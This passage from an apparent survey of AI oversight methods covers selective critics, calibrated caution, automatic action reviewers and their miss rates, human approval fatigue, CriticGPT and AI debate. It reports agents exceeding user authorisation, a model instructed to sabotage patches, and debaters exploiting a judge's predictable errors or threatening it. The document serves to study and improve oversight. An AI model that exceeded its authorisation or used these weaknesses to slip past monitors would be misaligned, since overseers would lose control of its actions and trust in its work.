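The same reasoning applies to calling a critic in the first place. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, studied agents that choose from a list of permitted actions at each step of a long task. Their critic can recommend a different action, which the agent then takes. If the agent's choice is wrong with probability e, the critic corrects a wrong choice with probability f, and a correction is worth G, then a call gains about efG. It is worth its cost c when

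e > c/(fG).

The agent can't observe e, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted actions. They use *entropy*, scaled from 0 to 1, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions. They also use the *margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most probable actions. The system adds 1 to the entropy if the margin is below a set limit, and calls the critic if the total exceeds a threshold. The margin detects ties that entropy misses. If the model gives 50% to each of two actions out of 20, the scaled entropy is only 0.23, but the margin is 0.

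The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The selective system also trained on its own successful attempts during the test, so the fairest comparisons are with other agents that did the same.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens (pieces of text) per task |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, no training | 24.6% | 55,000 |
| No critic, with training | 30.2% | 57,000 |
| Selective system with a critic call at every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
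| Older every-step critic method, with training | 74.2% | 341,000 |
| Selective critic, with training | 78.3% | 56,000 |

Calling the critic only at selected steps clearly saved money, using about a fifth as much text as either every-step system. The evidence that extra critique made the agent worse is less clear. The selective system beat the older method by only about five tasks out of 134, a smaller gap than the one between the two every-step systems. Extra calls could still do harm, because the critic was the same model with different instructions and could replace a good choice with a bad one.

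The estimate's main weakness is that it treats the model's probabilities as its real chances of being right, and a model can be confidently wrong. Early in the test, the average ambiguity score was 1.15 on tasks the agent completed and 1.13 on tasks it failed, so the score didn't distinguish between them. Late in the test, the averages were 0.45 on completed tasks and 1.30 on failed ones. The critic had already corrected some ambiguous steps, which may have hidden a difference at the start.

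The rule also ignores how much damage a mistake would do. An agent that is 98% sure it should delete a database would get no review, although a 2% chance of being wrong could easily justify one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests considering reversibility when deciding whether an agent needs permission.

### Adjusting caution to meet a target

It is often hard to estimate p for each action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead let the overseer choose an acceptable long-run failure rate, α. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), repeats four steps:

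1. The proposer offers several actions and gives each a utility score U. One of them is a *baseline action*, a cautious fallback such as doing nothing, which the method assumes never causes a loss.
2. A group of auxiliary overseers, such as smaller models, scores every action. For each overseer, the system takes the absolute difference between its score for an action and its score for the baseline. The sum of these differences is the action's penalty, Δ.
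3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. The weight λ sets how cautious the system is, and the baseline wins ties.
4. The system observes the resulting loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where η is a fixed step size.

With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to offset one failure, which matches the target of one failure in 20 actions.

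The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After n actions, the average loss is exactly α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn), where λ₀ is the starting weight and λₙ the current one. But λ can't keep rising, because above some level λ̄ the baseline always wins and causes no loss. The average loss is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n.

The excess over the target shrinks as n grows, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. The proof requires that at least one overseer gives each alternative a different score from the baseline.

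Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch served as the baseline. In about half of the tasks, the researchers secretly told the model to put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a calculation of how many tasks a weighted coin toss between the least and most thorough patches would solve with the same share of flawed patches.

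| Selection rule | Flawed patches chosen | Tasks solved | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

CCO kept the failure rate at or below each of these targets, but it solved only one to four more tasks out of 300 than the coin toss would. Most of the safety therefore came from using the baseline more often rather than from the overseers' ability to recognise flawed patches. Four random files may not have given them enough evidence. The penalty could also have discarded some of what they noticed, because it treats a patch scoring above the baseline the same as one scoring equally far below it.

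The target may also be a poor choice even when it is met. Compared with always using the baseline, the 5% setting solved 2.3 more tasks per hundred and let through five flawed patches. That is worthwhile only if a flawed patch does less than about half as much harm as a solved task does good. The tradeoff would probably be better with an ordinary agent, which wouldn't be told to sabotage half of its best work.

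When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%, CCO's failure rate at the 5% target was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In a text-based adventure game with labels for unethical actions, CCO with a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward, but a 5% target reduced the reward from 54.0 to 39.5.

CCO depends on developers noticing failures. If they notice only half of the flawed patches, CCO will hold the noticed failures at 5% while the true rate is about 10%. It also becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, so Overman and Bayati recommend separate monitoring for rare catastrophes.

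### Error rates of automatic reviewers

Developers of coding agents already use automatic reviewers to approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the reviewer for its coding agent. Edits inside the project and actions that only read files go ahead without review. Most other actions go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before giving a verdict. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

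| Reviewer | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The ordinary actions were 10,000 real actions taken by Anthropic employees' agents. The overeager actions were 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

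Whether the slower check is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose one in every 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, adding the slower check would prevent about 8,100 false blocks but let through about ten additional dangerous actions. The slower check is worth adding if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. A false block does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

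OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its agent Codex, which normally works in a *sandbox*, an environment with restricted access to files and the internet. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. But the approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved actions were dangerous.

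Error rates also depend on which cases the developers test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions. In that test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones.

### Whether people catch what the critic misses

Escalating to a person helps only if that person is likely to notice the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

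People added little even as a second check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed. Suppose a proposal has a 95% chance of being sound. If a person approves every sound proposal and catches 13.6% of unsound ones, their approval raises that chance to only 95.7%. That is well below a 99% threshold, so the overseer should refuse with or without that person's approval.

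These figures come from Anthropic, the product's developer, and support a product decision it had already made. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real data. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other evidence suggests that frequent requests wear people down. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request may show a script's name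 but not what the script will do to the user's files.

Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that allowed an action, forbade it, or told the agent to ask the user. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

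More information can also be too much to read. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, for this simple question. Reviewing each action separately is quicker, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that it can't reveal the combined effect of a series of permitted actions.

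Passi and Singh recommend showing reviewers a few signs that matter for the task. In a biology laboratory they observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and its answer was close enough to pass the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's method. For another task, the lead researcher used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance whether the data made sense. But the plot could still look normal if an indexing error had shifted every label by one video frame.

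## What does a written critique add to a verdict?

The plot of the fly's legs helped because it showed the lead researcher where to look. A written critique can do the same for a judge. If a critic only rejects Trae's patch, the maintainer must either trust the rejection or repeat the review. Suppose the critic also writes that urlize() still expects the old format, so a web address with an apostrophe will come out wrong. The critic has then done the hard part, searching the project for the problem, and the maintainer can confirm it by trying one such address.

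A made-up example shows how much this can help. A critic finds a real flaw in 60% of unsound patches and raises no objection to the rest, but invents a flaw in 40% of sound ones. If the maintainer trusts every objection, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.4, so an objection multiplies the odds that a patch is unsound by only 1.5. Suppose instead that the maintainer tests each objection, confirming 90% of the real flaws and mistakenly upholding 5% of the invented ones. Together they reject 54% of unsound patches and 2% of sound ones, so a confirmed objection multiplies the odds by 27. The earlier limit on β − γ still holds because it covers all the evidence the two use, including the maintainer's test.

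A critique helps much less when the critic approves, since there is rarely a short proof that a patch is harmless. In the example, 46% of the unsound patches still get through, mostly because the critic never objected to them.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

OpenAI researchers tested written critiques of summaries before language models could review much code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary places him in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game. Readers can confirm this from the passage, which calls the king "Minecraft Steve".

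In the main experiment, reviewers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the reviewers worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques by the model. With this help, reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. They also found a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help.

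The extra critiques might have been false alarms that reviewers copied without checking, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge each critique. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. If these figures cover the same critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor problems, usually something the summary had left out.

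The same work raises a problem for every method in this section. A model may detect that an answer is flawed without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues compared how well each model could write an answer, say whether an answer has a flaw, and write a critique that names the flaw. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear trend of models' ability to write critiques catching up with their ability to detect flaws as the models got larger. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. When that happens, the judge gets a verdict without reasons it can check.

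*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between detecting and explaining flaws on harder material. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or described what was wrong with it. Models then had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and name the actual error in each flawed one. The table gives the best result by any tested model on each task. The first score is F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1.

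| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the actual flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Solutions to very hard science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Solutions to theorem-based problems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | 40% |

The two columns use different measures, so the difference between them has no direct meaning, but models can be compared within each column. GPT-4o classified the science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the errors, which a test of verdicts alone would not have shown.

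The last row covers arguments in which the classification of the program is correct but the reason for it is mistaken. The best model identified the mistake in only 40% of cases, and a human expert in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some of these cases may be ambiguous.

Mistaken reasons are especially dangerous when the judge checks them. Suppose a critic rightly rejects Trae's broken patch, but gives the mistaken reason that escape() misses a character. The maintainer runs escape(), finds that it handles the character correctly, dismisses the objection, and accepts the patch. A maintainer who simply trusted the verdict would have rejected it.

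### Training a critic on planted bugs

Training a critic of code is difficult because the people who rate its critiques may not know what is wrong with the code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and record each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used its scores to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, through reinforcement learning.

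One program was supposed to block access to files outside a directory called "/safedir", but it only checked whether a file's full path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another directory whose name starts the same way would also pass. A judge who hadn't thought of this could quickly confirm it by trying "/safedir2".

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made naturally. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could certainly outperform the models.

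Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs, but they also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Invented bugs can lead even a careful judge to reject sound code. If the judge mistakenly upholds 5% of invented bugs and a critique of sound code contains four of them, the chance of a false rejection is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With ten invented bugs, it is about 40%. At its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages per answer, and the researchers could adjust this by changing how strongly their selection procedure favoured long critiques. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

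Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, which fits a division of labour in which the model finds problems and people confirm them. They still reported more invented problems than contractors who worked alone, so their checks missed some false objections.

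McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference doesn't measure how much the critique helped the reviewer, because the critic also selected which answers were reviewed. Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections, since there were no planted bugs to check the critiques against.

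The programs in these experiments were short and contained in a single file. The researchers did not study bugs that spread over many lines or several files, such as the one in Trae's patch.

### Whether a critique improves a weaker judge

The most direct test is whether a weak judge makes fewer errors after reading a critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this test on 976 programming contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matches the hidden grid exactly.

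The researchers paired a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model played both the proposer, which solved the problem and defended its answer, and the critic, which could agree or disagree. The judge read the exchange and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer with no opponent. The proposer always defended its own answer. Some earlier experiments had told the proposer to argue for a wrong answer, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

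The judge's score was its *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each kind is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of answers of that kind that the judge classified correctly and e is the total number of answers it misclassified. Macro-F1 prevents a judge from scoring well just by approving everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

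| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from critic, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
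| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, and any benefit in the other two was small. In those three, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed about the same. These points are probably shares of all the judge's verdicts, because a fall of that size as a share of incorrect answers only would be too small to explain the 23.7-point rise in the larger Qwen judge's F1 score on incorrect answers. If so, the critic kept that judge from approving roughly a third of the wrong answers, which made up about a quarter of all answers in its pairing.

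Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many correct answers when it saw only the proposed answer. Adding the critic's opening raised its approval of correct answers by 33.3 points and of wrong answers by 8.5. Its judgements improved overall, but in this shorter format the improvement came from approving more correct answers, not from catching more wrong ones.

Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the critic's benefit. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

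A longer exchange was no better than a single critique. In the successful pairings, a judge who read only the answer and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as a judge who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The extra speeches might still be useful for training, which the experiment did not test. For labelling existing answers, one critique takes less work and appears to be enough. Other experiments with several rounds of debate had more varied results, but in many of them the judge could not see all the evidence.

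### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check whether the critique is right instead of simply accepting and summarising it.

The first condition depends on the difference between the critic and the judge. In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that alone did not predict whether its critiques would help. The gpt-oss critic and the smaller Qwen critic had little to add, because the first was slightly worse at checking than its judge and the second was only 0.7 points better.

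To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. On the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 88% of the reviewed verdicts in both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. For the smaller Qwen pairing, it fell from 67% to 53%, and to 25% when the judge saw only the opening critique. A critique can therefore make a weak judge less likely to work through the problem itself.

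It isn't clear that both conditions are necessary. The two unsuccessful pairings met neither, so the data don't show what happens when the critic is better but the judge doesn't check. A judge who blindly trusted a much better critic would also make fewer errors. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic itself, so an overseer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdicts directly. Checking is most valuable when the overseer has reason to doubt the critic, for example after training that rewards it for winning arguments. These experiments didn't include such a critic. They also compared judges who saw a critique with judges who saw none, rather than with judges who saw only the same critic's verdict, so they can't show how much the written reasons contributed.

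Elasky and colleagues have only five pairings, so they treat the conditions as a well-supported hypothesis, not a general law. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of them were the only pairings tested on puzzles, so general ability or the type of task could explain some of the pattern. Even so, the conditions are a good reason to measure both models on labelled examples before using a critic, and to read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it tests the objections.

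The size of the benefit also depends on how well the judge does without help. The next table shows the results on the programming problems when the researchers kept the arguments the same but simplified the judge's instructions or replaced the judge with a stronger model.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
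| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while its score with one hardly changed. The last difference could be due to chance. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. In some debates where both sides correctly agreed that an answer was right, the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and rejected the answer. So telling a weak judge to be sceptical can produce false objections as well as real checks. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing. But the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

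Surprisingly, the critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers rather than by inventing flaws, especially on the puzzles. They may have invented fewer flaws because they were able to agree with an answer, whereas Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect.

Faulty tests can make a good critique look harmful. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the increase to errors in the tasks and tests. One task asked for the dates from a start date through an end date. For 1 through 10 January, a correct program returns ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. The judge approved programs that returned ten, and the benchmark counted these as false acceptances. The researchers' automated review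 found possible faults in 57% of the tasks. A critic can exploit such faults by truthfully pointing out that correct code will fail the test.

### Correct until someone objects

All these experiments need labels to show which answers are right. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask how to compare models when nobody can supply such labels. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Marro and colleagues therefore propose "critique-resilient correctness". An answer meets this standard if a given set of critics, working under a fixed procedure, produces no objection that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget. Critics can object that the answer contains an error or is too obscure to check. The verifier can uphold an objection, reject it or leave it unresolved, but it must never uphold a false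 one.

The researchers tried this with eight language models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, along with its own answer, and kept the question only if the answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it accepted or objected to each answer. A panel of models ruled on each objection and referred the case to people if the panel was not unanimous. The question writers objected to 618 of the 1,819 answers, and the panels unanimously upheld 566 of those objections. The models' final rankings agreed well with their scores in ordinary mathematics competitions.

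The procedure seems useful for ranking models, but an answer can survive it and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues checked pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs were contradictory. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, though the definition counts both as correct. When one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, between 14.5% and 18.3% of pairs were contradictory. Among the four strongest models, the share was at most 0.4%.

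Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as critics improve. But the comparison groups pairs by which model wrote the answers, not by which model criticised them, so it mainly shows that weaker models leave more undetected errors. It also misses errors that two models share, because two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged about 97% or more of the top four models' answers correct, which suggests that shared errors were rare, unless GPT-5.4 makes them too.

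Under this definition, whether a claim counts as correct depends heavily on who checks it. A critic who knows only the Fermat test could never object to the claim that 561 is prime, so the claim would count as "correct". It would become "incorrect" once a second critic tried dividing 561 by 3. A larger budget can have the same effect if it gives the verifier time to check a long counterexample. Marro and colleagues state this dependence openly and consider it an advantage, since they can run the same questions again with better critics.

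The number of critics also matters, as the number of critic calls did in the committee procedure. In the experiment, seven other models critiqued a question's original answer, but only the model that had written the question critiqued each later answer. The same label therefore covers two different levels of scrutiny.

To judge what it means that an answer survived critique, an overseer needs to know how often the critics miss errors. Marro and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques. Even GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of questions correctly, reached 95%. But these figures probably cover only the objections that the critics made. The published F1 scores are almost exactly what they would be if the data included no cases where the critic and GPT-5.4 agreed that an answer had no flaw. For GPT-3.5, an agreement rate of 0.953 would then give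 an F1 score of 2 × 0.953/1.953 = 0.976, which matches the published score. If so, the figures show that the objections were usually right but are little help in estimating how many errors the critics missed.

The game's results can't provide the missing number either. Marro and colleagues explain that an answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic overlooked a mistake, and the recorded outcome is the same. They therefore give each model a single score that covers both question-writing and criticism. Disagreements between critics provide some information, because when the verifier upholds an objection that only one critic raised, the others missed an error.

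Planted errors, like those used to train CriticGPT, give a more direct estimate of how often critics catch wrong answers. Suppose 80% of answers are correct before any review and the verifier never upholds a false objection. If the critics catch 70% of the wrong answers, an answer that survives review is correct with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%. If they catch only 20%, the probability is 83%, barely above the original 80%. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the ones the proposer really makes.

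## Can the rules of a debate make the honest side win?

A critique helps only if the judge can check it. When it is too hard to check, the proposer can answer it, the critic can attack the answer, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can settle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training AI systems on such exchanges. Two copies of a model each answer a question, such as what action to take next, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the winner, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Neither side has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer.

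The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as a question for experiments. But the rules of a debate also affect how hard it is to lie, and researchers have proved that the honest side can win under some rules.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose a ledger contains 1,024 numbers. Each happens to be 50, so the true total is 51,200. The judge has time to look up one number and do a few additions. Alice, the proposer, claims the total is 51,300, and Bob, the critic, disagrees.

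The rules require Alice to state a total for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 51,300, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds it is a single number. Alice has to claim this number is something other than 50. The judge looks it up, and Bob wins.

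If Alice had claimed 51,200 and given correct subtotals, Bob could not have pointed to a wrong half. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both of them, even though the judge never adds up the ledger. A ledger of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues apply the procedure to a harder problem, counting the primes below a very large number, 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ candidates, but after n rounds the judge only has to test whether one of them is prime.

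Debates about everyday questions can be short for the same reason. In another example from the paper, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but the debaters follow only one branch. If both always choose their strongest reply, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

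### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a way to measure how much debate adds. H is the judge's verdict on a question q and the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. The judge must reach this verdict in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

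| Statements in the debate | Alice can win if | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

With no debate, the judge can decide only the problems it can solve alone. With one statement, Alice can give the judge a solution to check, such as a completed Sudoku grid. With two, she wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply. Longer debates extend this pattern up to *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves. Two expert programs can settle this by playing the game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

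The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge must also be able to confirm the facts on which the debate ends. For example, a debate can't settle how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does show that the judge's limited time need not be the obstacle, so most later work has examined the other assumptions.

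### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

A debate over the ledger ends when the judge checks a single number, so misreading that number decides the debate. Suppose a smudge makes the judge read line 613 as 150 instead of 50. The judge reads the other 1,023 lines correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. If Alice reports line 613 as 150 and every other line honestly, Bob can only trace the error to line 613, where the judge sides with Alice, so she wins every time. A dishonest Bob can use the same smudge against an honest Alice by disputing whichever half contains line 613.

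A judge who misread each line at random 1% of the time would be less accurate on average but much safer. An honest Bob would win 99% of the debates, and repeating the debate would remove most of the remaining risk. How well somebody judges a debate therefore depends less on their average accuracy than on whether the debaters can predict their mistakes.

People make many predictable mistakes. Irving and colleagues discuss *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that the judge rejects. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares such weaknesses to software bugs that a debater may learn to exploit. It also points out that a debater could bribe or threaten the judge even if it couldn't follow through, as long as the judge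 believed it.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as a possible remedy. In the ledger debate, this helps only if the judges misread different lines. Suppose each judge always misreads a fixed 1% of the lines, and which lines those are is independent from judge to judge. A majority of three then has a 0.03% chance of misreading any given line. But Alice needs just one line that the majority misreads, and the chance that the ledger contains one is 26%. With five judges, that chance falls to 1%.

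A longer ledger gives Alice more places to look for a line that would fool the judges. In a ledger of a million lines, about ten would fool a majority of the five judges, so the jury has to grow with the size of the problem. If all judges misread line 613, a jury of any size will make the same mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has looked for a remedy in the choice of question to debate. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts from a procedure M that would take too much work to run in full, typically a tree of reasoning with human judgements at its ends. The debate protocol aims to get M's answer while skipping most of the steps. At best the debate returns the answer M would have given, so M itself must include protection against human error. The designer of M decides whether to include counterarguments, when to consult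 people and how to train them. For the ledger, M might compare each line with the original receipt, so that a smudge no longer affects the total.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could win the ledger debate because he could add up each half himself and see which was wrong. With limited computing power, he may not be able to. Beth Barnes identified this difficulty in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). One debater can quickly produce a bad argument that the other cannot quickly refute.

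Suppose Alice argues that a change to escape() is safe because each of the 1,000 functions that depend on it still works. In fact, one of them, urlize(), is broken. Bob has time to test ten functions, so his chance of finding the flaw is 1%. If he doesn't find it and guesses, he will almost certainly name a function that works, and the judge will rule for Alice. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so even reading her thoughts might not help Bob find it.

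Bob may still have good reason to doubt her conclusion. If each of the 1,000 claims independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%. But the judge can't award him the win for this objection, because he could make the same objection to a sound argument of the same length.

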